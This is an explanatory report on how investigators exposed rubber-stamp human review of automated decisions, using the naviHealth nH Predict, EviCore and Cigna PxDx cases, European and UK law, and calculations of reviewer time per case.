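# How journalists, ombudsmen and litigants uncovered nominal human review of automated decisions

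## What was promised, and what real review would require

In automated decision-making, software makes a decision about someone, or recommends one that a person signs off. Health insurers use it to decide whether to pay for a treatment, and welfare agencies use it to stop benefits or reclaim money. The organisations that run these systems often promise that a person will review each case before anyone receives an unfavourable decision.

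Human review is nominal when it exists on paper but the reviewer does not weigh the individual case. The person concerned cannot tell this from the decision letter, which has a name or job title at the bottom either way. A signature shows that the decision was approved under someone's name or login, but not that anyone considered it. The organisation that promised the review holds the records that would show whether it was real, such as logs of opened files, staff instructions and counts of how often reviewers disagreed with the automated decision. Journalists, ombudsmen and litigants have had to force the release of those records or find other evidence.

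### How a case reaches a signature

Usually, data about a person, such as a claim form, a diagnosis code or a tax record, enter a system. Software scores the case or matches it against a rule or another database, and a threshold turns the result into a proposed outcome. The case then joins a reviewer's queue, the reviewer signs it, and a letter goes out.

Review can become empty at any of these steps, often without anyone being lazy. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes many of the weak points. Some are in the data. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary sum look like fraud, and an address field may be blank because the person lives at a protected address. A human would spot either problem quickly, but only with access to information beyond what the software processed.

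The threshold matters too, because it can determine which cases a person ever sees. On the reviewer's screen, a risk score in red suggests guilt before the reviewer has read the case, and people tend to anchor on whatever they see first. If the screen offers only yes or no, a caseworker who might once have found a tailored solution no longer can. At the signing stage the danger is volume, as with the doctors at the US insurer Cigna who signed off denials in bulk. If a person looks at a case only when someone complains about the decision letter, the software has already made the decision.

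### Five claims in one sentence

"A human reviewed it" sounds like a single statement of fact. It bundles together at least five:

1. A person was involved in the decision.
2. That person saw the case file.
3. The person had the time and information to judge it.
4. The person was free to disagree with the software.
5. The person weighed this case.

Showing that people were involved in a decision takes different evidence from showing that they reviewed it, and organisations easily offer proof of the first as though it proved the second. A staff chart that includes a review team is evidence that people were involved, but not that any of them opened a file.

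Regulators and companies can disagree about whether a human was involved at all. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator, CNIL, which cooperated on the case, reported in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the finding rested on a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber replied that its policies include human reviews and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed,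 and no court has given a final ruling.

Whether the reviewer saw the file is easier to establish, since many systems log who opened what. An entry does not prove that the reviewer read the file, because people can open a document without reading it. But if the system logs every access and has no entry for the reviewer before the signature, the reviewer did not read the file in that system before signing.

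Time is harder to judge because no universal minimum exists. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens declines to set one because the time needed depends on the decision, but it says that less time makes review less meaningful and warns about daily quotas. It cites research by Ben Wagner on people who moderated content for a large social network after an algorithm had flagged it. They typically had a few seconds per item, and Wagner concluded that they were there partly to suggest human agency where there was very little. Handle time, the time a reviewer spends on one case, can therefore rule out real review if it is too short for anyone to read the file. A longer handle time is much weaker evidence that real review took place, because the reviewer may have spent it waiting for a page to load.

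A job description may give the reviewer full power to overrule the software while the working culture punishes anyone who does. In the Polish public employment service, for example, the formal rules let staff overrule the algorithm, but they rarely did. A handbook said that the system recorded every change they made to its data, and a trainer warned them that they would have to explain corrections to the ministry.

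The remaining claim, and the one people care about, is that the reviewer weighed this case. Outsiders can't observe someone's thinking, so they can only infer it from traces such as a note that mentions a fact peculiar to the case, a phone call to ask about a missing document, or a departure from the recommendation. This evidence can mislead in either direction. Staff can paste notes from a template, and a reviewer who agreed with the software a thousand times in a row may have had a thousand easy cases. Asking the reviewer is of limited help, because few people remember one file among thousands, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, can leave reviewers sincerely believing they exercised judgement when they did not.

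Investigators can still usually show that the promised review did not take place by disproving any one of the first four claims, although proving all four shows only that it could have. A reviewer who saw none of the facts, or had two seconds, did not weigh the case, even if they signed the decision. A reviewer with no power to disagree might have thought hard about the case, but that thinking could not have changed the outcome.

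Organisations can test their own reviewers more directly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that they slip deliberately wrong outputs into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them, or have reviewers decide some cases before seeing the algorithm's answer and then compare the two. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends something similar, along with a maximum workload per shift, a record of every override and regular sampling of decision logs. Outsiders can almost never plant a false case in an insurer's queue, but they can ask an organisation that follows the checklist for its results. Even a planted error tests only a reviewer's general alertness, and can't show what happened in a particular claimant's file.

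Review has to be judged case by case, because it can be real for some people and nominal for others in the same queue. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found this when it examined automated recruitment tools for *Meaningful human involvement*. Most employers believed that their managers made the decisions with help from the software, but the evidence the regulator saw suggested otherwise. In one case study, a hiring manager had been trained to review every candidate's score, which the software showed as red, amber or green. In practice the manager concentrated on the greens, looked at some of the ambers and glanced at the reds before rejecting them, so the red candidates got only nominal review. An average across the whole queue would hide this from those candidates, who have the most reason to complain.

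### Where the law draws the line

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces Europe's restrictions on automated decisions to a French law of 1978 on court decisions. Their current form is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusal of a social benefit. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by statute or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that fits none of these exceptions has a strong incentive to say that a human took part, because Article 22 then no longer applies.

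The EU's data protection authorities anticipated the move in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". They expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. This rules out pure rubber-stamping but leaves a good deal open, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concedes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the press release for its final guidance of July 2025, the authority singled out time pressure and unclear systems as factors that can affect the outcome.

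The CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled on credit scoring in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks a score for how likely a person is to repay. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank decides on the loan. As Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains, the Court gave weight to the fact that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". In a letter to the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, the Dutch government took the ruling to apply even where a human makes the final decision.

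This framing is useful to outside investigators because they can count outcomes. If those outcomes follow the score closely enough, nobody has to establish what a loan officer was thinking. But the judges gave no percentage for "strongly", and their case concerned a score that one company supplies to another. It is less clear how far their reasoning applies to an insurer whose own staff review the output of its own software.

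Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that declare whether a given kind of case has meaningful human involvement.

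The UK test now serves a different purpose from the EU one. Organisations may take most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and give them access to human intervention. Public Law Project, a campaigning legal charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that this removes an existing right for all decisions except those that use "special category" data. Health data fall into that category, so the stricter rule still covers many decisions about medical claims and disability benefits. For other decisions, an organisation that claims human review is now claiming exemption from the safeguards rather than from a ban.

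The same section sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them. An official who has an override button but never uses it would seem to satisfy that test, although under the general test, as the regulator reads it, that official's involvement would be a token gesture.

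That reading appears in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (draft guidance, March 2026). The regulator expects a reviewer to assess the decision while the assessment can still affect the outcome, to be able to influence that outcome, and to have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also understand the system's logic and limits and take the relevant data into account. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. Organisations should also keep a record of how the human took part, and if they do, investigators should request that record first.

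The guidance was still unfinished in November 2026, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed it among forthcoming work. The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which they need not do with ordinary guidance.

Promises of human review appear in contracts and sector-specific statutes as well as in data protection law. The wording of UnitedHealth's plan documents about who makes coverage decisions became the basis of a lawsuit. Australian social security law left the cancellation of a job-seeker's payment to an official's discretion, but an automated process cancelled payments. The source of the promise changes what a challenger has to prove. If a policy says that a physician decides, evidence that no physician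 took part shows that the promise was broken, without any argument over what "meaningful" review is. That argument is still needed if a physician signed hundreds of cases at a sitting.

### Poor review and wrong outcomes

A bad decision does not prove that nobody reviewed it. A careful reviewer can read the whole file and still get it wrong, while a careless one who signs everything will be right whenever the software is right.

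Real human review can make decisions less accurate. Suppose that software gets 95 cases in 100 right. A reviewer who approves all 100 unread leaves 95 correct decisions without having reviewed any of them. A conscientious reviewer who studies every file, catches three of the five errors and wrongly overturns six sound recommendations leaves 92. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens makes the general point that human judgement is not always better. People have biases of their own, and some distrust an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate.

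An insurer's error rate, whether low or high, does not show whether its doctors read the files. Doctors who read carefully can still make many errors if the records are incomplete or the rule they apply is bad. An error is evidence that a file was not read when any reader would have caught it, such as a refusal for lack of a document that was already in the file.

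## Leaked documents and employees' accounts

Employees who leak documents or talk to reporters can reveal what outsiders do not normally see, such as reviewers' performance targets, their training scripts, the messages they send each other when a decision looks wrong, and the screen that displays the software's answer. This material is most useful for judging whether reviewers had enough time and information and were free to disagree with the software.

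Casey Ross and Bob Herman based much of "Denied by AI", their 2023 series for the health news site STAT, on leaked documents and employees' accounts. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints four of the articles. They concern naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care (nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay). Its customers are insurers in Medicare Advantage, through which private companies provide US public health cover to older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of those insurers, acquired naviHealth in May 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

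### What nH Predict does and who sees the answer

naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home. A case manager, whom the company calls a care coordinator and who is usually a nurse or therapist, types in the main diagnosis and any other medical problems. Then come drop-down questions. How much trouble does the patient have eating with a spoon? Can the patient read and understand a newspaper? How much help do they need to get to the toilet? The software compares the answers, along with the patient's age and living situation, with a database of 6 million earlier patients. Within minutes it returns an expected length of stay, a target discharge date and estimates of the therapy and help the patient will need. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing, the answer was 17 days.

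That figure is based on other patients' stays. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that how long past patients stayed also depended on their family support, how accessible their homes were and whether they could afford to stay. If poorer patients left early because they ran out of money, the software will treat early departure as normal. An average is also a poor guide for patients who are sicker than most. naviHealth had published no studies of the predictions' accuracy.

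The coordinator sees the prediction first, and supervisors can later compare it with the actual stay. Under one training document, coordinators were to discuss the prediction twice with the patient and the nursing home's clinicians, on the first visit and again 24 to 48 hours before a denial. Patients did not necessarily get the report itself. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents patients, often found the report only after filing a legal complaint, although naviHealth said it routinely shared the findings.

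In at least one case, the physician saw the prediction too. The software's estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days. Two days before her denial, a naviHealth medical director (a physician employed to decide whether care is medically necessary) cited that estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes from that month recorded that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help, and a federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". This happened in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, so the case does not show what happened under the new owner.

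### The 1% target

In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected. For 2023 it tightened the target to "<1% overall", according to a document listing one case manager's performance goals. The company applied the target to the total days for all of a case manager's patients. Under the 2023 target, if the software projected 100 days in total for ten people, they could stay 101 days between them. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) describes the targets as keeping stays within 3% and then 1% of the projection, which is easy to misread as a limit on each patient.

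A target for the patients' combined days leaves more room than a limit on each patient would. Suppose the software projects ten days for each of the ten patients, and one of them returns to hospital after two. The 2023 target counted such short stays, so the other nine could exceed their projections by nine days in total. A case manager could seek extra days for one very sick patient and still meet the target, provided another patient left early. If nobody did, the ten patients could exceed their projections by only one day in total.

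Former case managers told STAT that supervisors focused on this number and that missing it could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom naviHealth fired in 2023, said her supervisors held her first to 3% and then to 1%, whatever complications her patients developed. Other employees said managers questioned whether people who repeatedly deviated from the algorithm needed retraining. In a training document, naviHealth suggested that if a nurse argued a patient was unsafe to leave, coordinators reply that the projections came from comparisons with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A coordinator who follows that script assumes the prediction is right unless the nursing home proves otherwise. The company said it had designed the document to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

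naviHealth also said that the 1% figure drew on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. Missing it would lead a supervisor to look into the reasons, the company said, and nobody would apply it to an individual patient's care. A leaked presentation gives this some support, since the case managers it covered met the target early in 2023 and drifted above it in the summer. The target was not a hard stop.

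It also applied to case managers, who could not issue denials. Physicians could, and the evidence about them comes mainly from internal messages sent in 2021. Several employees complained that physicians had cut off patients the employees had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed days of intravenous antibiotics. One physician kept overturning recommendations for more care, and a supervisor told staff that this physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

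That remark is the series' most direct evidence of nominal review, but it is one supervisor's opinion of one doctor, perhaps offered to calm angry staff. A log showing that the doctor never opened the files would be much stronger evidence. A senior manager at naviHealth said the company was unaware of the complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

### How reporters check a leak

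A leaked document may be a forgery, or a draft that nobody adopted. Ross and Herman found the 1% target in two places, the individual's performance goals and the presentation, which managers had shared with a larger group of employees, so a single supervisor probably did not invent it. Former employees described working under the target. The reporters interviewed five for their July article on the internal complaints and three for their November article on the target. Agreement between such sources is the strongest evidence when they did not get the story from each other, but readers can rarely check this if the sources are anonymous.

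According to records that STAT obtained, nH Predict estimated that Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare patient with a broken leg, would need 15 days in a nursing home, until about 18 August 2020. A couple of days after that date, she received notice that payment had ended. She still could not put weight on the leg, and staff were moving her with a hoist. A judge later ordered the insurer to pay in full. The timing fits what employees said about discharge dates. But reporters tend to hear about patients who have a grievance, so a few matching cases cannot show how often payment stopped on or near the predicted day.

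The company's reply is often the best check on a leaked document, because the company may confirm that the document is genuine while disputing what it means. NaviHealth's spokesperson effectively confirmed that the 1% target existed by explaining that it was only one of several measures.

The December article began with tips from employees, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* entry. Internal documents listed requests for rehabilitation that frontline staff had to send straight to a physician, including those from most permanent nursing home residents, from people whose dementia affected their therapy and from people with wounds. naviHealth confirmed to STAT that it had relaxed these restrictions in November 2023, and said it had sent such cases to physicians because they were complex. It rejected a claim by a current and a former employee that the physicians almost always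 denied the requests. The employees did not know the denial rate, and naviHealth said it didn't either. The reporting therefore firmly establishes the routing rules, but its evidence of their effect on patients is limited to what two people remembered.

### UnitedHealth's account of the workflow

UnitedHealth described its process more fully in February 2026, while opposing demands for documents in a lawsuit by patients and their families. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company said it had about 2,000 care coordinators. About 1,500 follow patients already in nursing homes, and 460 handle prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before treatment. They may approve care but not deny it. If they cannot establish that a patient meets Medicare's criteria, they refer the case to one of about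 122 medical directors, who make all the denials.

According to this account, nH Predict is a planning aid. It helps coordinators arrange home care or order safety equipment in good time, and choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies. The coordinator has the final say over the review dates. The medical directors then apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict".

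That last phrase comes from the company's lawyers. They cite a sworn declaration by Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, but its wording is different. Druga stated that naviHealth does not use the software or its reports to deny care, and that only medical directors make denials, by applying the Medicare criteria. Druga also stated that from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a prior authorization request for nursing home care to a medical director. The lawyers wrote that medical directors had "never relied" on the software in such reviews. That may be true, but Druga did not explain what the reports were for or whether the physicians read them.

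### How both accounts could be true

Most of what the employees described is consistent with the workflow UnitedHealth describes. If the software predicts a 17-day stay, the coordinator uses that prediction to set a review date. According to STAT, naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day projected. At the review, the coordinator can approve more days, which count against the target, or refer the case to a physician. Any denial is then made by a physician, as UnitedHealth says. But the prediction influences when someone considers whether the patient should leave, and the target gives the coordinator a reason not to extend the stay.

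Repeated reviews also make a denial more likely. If a physician has a one-in-five chance of ending payment at each review, independently of earlier decisions, a patient has about a two-in-three chance of at least one denial over five reviews, even though the physician's standard never changes. One former case manager said that a supervisor told her to request fresh records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the review process could start again. Gloria Bent got two denials of her husband's care overturned in 2022 but lost against a third, which arrived a few days after her second win. naviHealth said that repeat denials can have ordinary causes, such as the completion of a ramp that a patient needed at home, or disagreement with the outside body that had ruled for the patient.

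The two sides in the lawsuit have argued over whether pressure on coordinators matters. UnitedHealth Group contended that coordinators' performance measures could not show how medical directors decide, because coordinators cannot issue denials. The patients' lawyers alleged in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) that coordinators recommend denials and that the company evaluates them on how closely they follow nH Predict. In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota called the coordinators' documents "directly relevant" but did not decide which side's description was right.

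Routing can't explain everything, though. A physician who read each file carefully would respond to a premature referral by approving more days, so a schedule built around the prediction does the most harm when physicians refuse too readily. Routing also doesn't explain the refusals for patients on antibiotics, because the coordinators in those cases had asked for more time. The leaked messages don't show whether the physicians weighed the files and disagreed or didn't weigh them at all. Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, told STAT that naviHealth's physicians seldom seemed to know much about the patient under discussion. But Sandin often persuaded them to approve inpatient rehabilitation, so they evidently could change the outcome when pressed.

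### EviCore and the adjustable threshold

In 2024 the news organisations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported on EviCore, which the insurer Cigna owns. EviCore handles prior authorization for more than 100 insurers, whose plans cover about 100 million people. Its algorithm can approve a request but cannot refuse one. Requests that it does not approve go to in-house nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue a final denial, which on paper looks like a strong safeguard.

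Five former employees said EviCore could adjust its algorithm, which some insiders called "the dial", to send more or fewer requests to human reviewers. They said the algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval, and a person has to look at any request that scores below a threshold the company chooses. They gave 75% and 95% as examples of possible thresholds.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 requests, 100 score below 75%, with an average of 60%, and another 300 score between 75% and 95%, with an average of 85%. If the scores are accurate, a threshold of 75% sends 100 requests to doctors, who deny 40 of them. Raising the threshold to 95% sends them 400 requests and leads to 85 denials, even though the doctors apply the same standard and sign every denial in both cases.

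EviCore had a financial interest in the threshold. Under some contracts, it takes on the cost of a category of care, such as MRI scans, and keeps or shares whatever it saves compared with the insurer's usual spending. Former employees said it sometimes adjusted the algorithm without its clients' knowledge when savings looked too small to justify a contract. It could also relax the threshold if doctors or employers complained about too many refusals. One former employee said Aetna and Cigna had requested "high touch" plans, which sent more cases to reviewers. Aetna did not directly say whether it used these plans, and Cigna did not answer questions about them.

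The companies' general denials do not contradict this. Aetna said it never automates medical necessity denials, and Cigna said on EviCore's behalf that it uses algorithms only to speed up approvals. Both statements could be accurate at any threshold, because raising it only reduces the number of requests approved automatically. Cigna added that the teams who develop the algorithms and negotiate the contracts work separately from the reviewers. But the threshold could change how many denials reviewers issue even if they did not know about it.

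Some of the additional denials may well be correct. Insurers require prior authorization partly because doctors do order useless or harmful procedures, and a person may notice a problem that the algorithm missed. The threshold is therefore weak evidence of whether EviCore's doctors weighed the cases they received. Better evidence comes from Gail Miller, a physician who worked there for nine months from 2018. Miller said a supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes, and that the requests often came from doctors outside Miller's specialty.

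Official figures only loosely support the former employees' account. In Arkansas, which makes companies publish their denial rates, EviCore has refused almost 20% of requests in full or in part since 2021, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans nationally in 2022. But EviCore specialises in expensive procedures and might refuse more requests than an ordinary insurer wherever it set the threshold. Comparing denials before and after each logged change to the settings would be a far better test.

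### What leaks leave out

Leaked documents can be incomplete because the leaker chooses them. An employee who is angry about a target will leak the target, but may not think to include a memo that tells staff to approve anyone on intravenous antibiotics. Even a complete set goes out of date when the company changes its process. naviHealth, for example, stopped running nH Predict reports for prior authorization in May 2023 and relaxed its routing rules that November. After such changes, a company can truthfully describe its current workflow without addressing the earlier one.

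The employees who talk to reporters are not a random sample either. Lynch had lost her job, partly for missing the target and partly for missing paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Only a few others spoke to STAT, from a workforce that now includes some 2,000 coordinators. Some of what they said was favorable, which makes their accounts more credible. Several said that the algorithm was useful and that the problem was how managers applied it. One former coordinator approved of getting patients home sooner because that lowers the risk of infection. Lynch was upset by the treatment of a 78-year-old patient who could not yet climb the stairs at home after knee surgery, but she conceded that Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay.

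A target, even a genuine and current one, is evidence of pressure on reviewers but not of what a reviewer did with a particular file. A case manager with a 1% target may have approved three extra weeks for a patient, and a physician with no target may have signed without reading the file. A record from the case itself, such as the medical director's note about Frances Walter, is better evidence of what the reviewer did. So are leaked logs of reviewers' work, such as the Cigna scorecards that reporters used to calculate how long the company's doctors spent on each denial.

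## Calculating how long a reviewer spent on each case

The Cigna scorecards were monthly spreadsheets that listed the insurer's medical directors and how many cases each had handled. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum saw figures for the start of 2022. In March 2023 they reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Outsiders without timing data can make a rougher estimate if they know the number of cases and roughly how many hours the reviewer worked.

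### How Cigna denied claims in batches

The claims went through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it will pay for each test or treatment. Doctors submit bills with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software pays the bill if the codes match on Cigna's list; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, who signs the denial. Former employees said the directors signed denials in batches, without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

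Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whose team built the system for Cigna, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims. He argued that Cigna had a right to refuse these claims, and that checking each one by hand would have been an "administrative hassle" that required hiring many more doctors.

In the usual process, a nurse screens a claim before a medical director reviews it, and former executives said a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay small bills without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Its officials estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and Cigna added the test. An ordinary review would have cost more than $135, so the denials were worth issuing only if doctors spent almost no time on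 them.

In one document, the company estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of 300,000 denials would go unchallenged, and the first signature would be the only human involvement in those claims.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, was one of those who appealed. A blood test in the autumn of 2021 confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. Cheryl Dopke, a Cigna medical director, signed the denial letter. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he probably could not have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer then examined his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

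### Dividing time by cases

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. One doctor could do that in two and a half working weeks.

ProPublica attributed the 1.2-second figure to company documents but did not explain how Cigna arrived at it. It could be a measurement, an estimate or a planning assumption. The scorecard lists how many claims each doctor denied, which allows a check that doesn't depend on that figure. Dopke denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Two months contain about 40 eight-hour working days, or 1,152,000 seconds. That leaves an average of about 9.5 seconds per claim, even if Dopke did nothing else.

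The general formula is:

*average time per case ≤ total time available ÷ number of cases*

This is an upper bound because a reviewer can't spend more time on cases than they spend working, and every minute they spend on something else lowers the true average. Former Cigna doctors said the PxDx column counted denials. If Dopke also looked at flagged claims and approved them, the average time per claim was even shorter.

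The true average could be far below the bound. At 1.2 seconds each, Dopke's denials would have taken about 40 hours over two months, or an hour per working day. At the former doctor's pace of 50 in 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds each, they would have taken less than seven hours in total. The count is consistent with either pace, but it rules out an average long enough to read a patient's file.

The calculation also holds up under generous assumptions about working hours. If Dopke had worked 12 hours a day on all 59 days, including weekends, the limit would rise to 21 seconds, and with no breaks or sleep it would be 42. An insurer could challenge the calculation more effectively by disputing the number of cases, for instance by showing that several doctors signed under one name. But two other medical directors also had high totals. Over two months, Richard Capek denied more than 80,000 claims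 and Paul Rossi more than 63,000, which gives limits of about 14 and 18 seconds under ordinary working hours.

An average can hide a few careful reviews among many instant ones, but the total time limits how many careful reviews there could have been. Spending four minutes on each of 4,800 claims would have taken all of Dopke's 320 hours. So at most 4% of the 121,000 claims could have received four minutes, even if Dopke signed the rest instantly. At most 16% could have received one minute.

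This does not show which claims were in the 4%. The calculation makes it very likely that Dopke did not study van Terheyden's claim, but proving it would require a log for that claim. A claimant also has to show that their case was in the fast queue. Six patients sued Cigna over PxDx in California. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that three of them had not had their claims reviewed through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. They had no evidence to the contrary, so they could not challenge the system.

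### Cigna's reply

Before the article appeared, Cigna told the reporters it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. After publication, it listed four things it considered misleading, none of which concerned the 1.2-second figure. ProPublica went through the list in a follow-up story.

In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". The company said it used the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. On a web page rebutting the story, Cigna added that it automatically pays 94% of the claims subject to this review and that medical directors review those whose codes don't match. Cigna did not say how long the directors spend on each claim.

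In May 2025, Cigna's lawyers disputed the timing in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in the California case. They called the 1.2 seconds "inaccurate" and said that discovery would show this, but they gave no figure of their own. They said that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial, and that directors could work efficiently because the coverage policies already reflected the medical research.

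This argument has some merit. Deciding when a vitamin D test is useful takes medical knowledge, but checking a bill against an insurer's list of approved diagnoses is clerical work. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* pointed out that many insurers and Medicare have coverage rules that tie tests to diagnosis codes. It also criticized ProPublica for not reporting which codes van Terheyden's doctor submitted. Without them, readers can't tell whether the problem was Cigna's rule or how someone had filled in the bill. Cigna says that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code and be paid automatically.

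But the software had already checked the codes. By Cigna's count, more than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test. To confirm the mismatch, a director would have had to compare the patient's code with all of them, which would be difficult in 9.5 seconds and impossible in 1.2. A director who trusted the software could be much quicker, but then the review added little except a signature. Cigna's argument therefore supports automating these denials openly more than it supports describing them as a doctor's decisions.

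A doctor judging an individual case also needs facts that the codes may leave out. The outside reviewer who sided with van Terheyden had examined his medical record. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims routed for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, which goes beyond catching billing errors.

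The patients' plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna had argued that it complied because doctors were the ones using PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument, holding that the plans could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the algorithm. The ruling shows why the 1.2 seconds would matter legally, but a judge at that stage of a lawsuit has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so it is not evidence that the figure is correct.

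### Four minutes for a prior authorization

Cigna gave its doctors longer for other kinds of work. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports the experience of Debby Day, a medical director there from 2005 until 2022. It draws on Cigna's internal dashboards for January and February 2022, which listed a handle time for each type of task: four minutes for a prior authorization, four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, and between two and five for most drug requests. Gail Miller described a four-minute pace at EviCore too.

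Cigna said these handle times were the average its medical directors took, which would mean some cases took much longer than four minutes. Day and others said the times were the maximum a director was supposed to take, in which case they were a target that doctors may have missed.

The dashboards may also explain the 1.2 seconds, which is exactly 0.02 minutes. If Cigna listed a handle time for PxDx claims in minutes, the reporters may have converted it to seconds. This is a guess. If it is right, the 0.02 was probably rounded, so the unrounded figure could be anything from 0.9 to 1.5 seconds. The dispute over whether a handle time is an average or a limit would also apply to it.

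If doctors had spent four minutes on each PxDx denial, the time allotted to a prior authorization, they would have needed 20,000 hours over the two months. That is full-time work for about 63 doctors, and Cigna shared the dashboard with just over 70. Muney was right that Cigna would have had to hire many more doctors to review the claims individually.

Each doctor on the dashboard also had a percentage score. Cigna wouldn't explain how it calculated the score, so the reporters worked it out. They multiplied the number of cases of each type by its handle time, added up the results and divided the total by the hours the doctor had worked. For example, a doctor who decides 1,500 prior authorizations in a 160-hour month is credited with 100 hours of work and scores 62.5%. To reach 70% in the same hours, the doctor would have to decide another 180.

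Rucker and Armstrong found that this formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors. For all but one of the others, it came within one or two percentage points. Cigna said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate but wouldn't say how. The close match makes it unlikely that someone had garbled the copy, because random errors would have broken the relationship between the columns. It doesn't prove that Cigna had counted the cases correctly.

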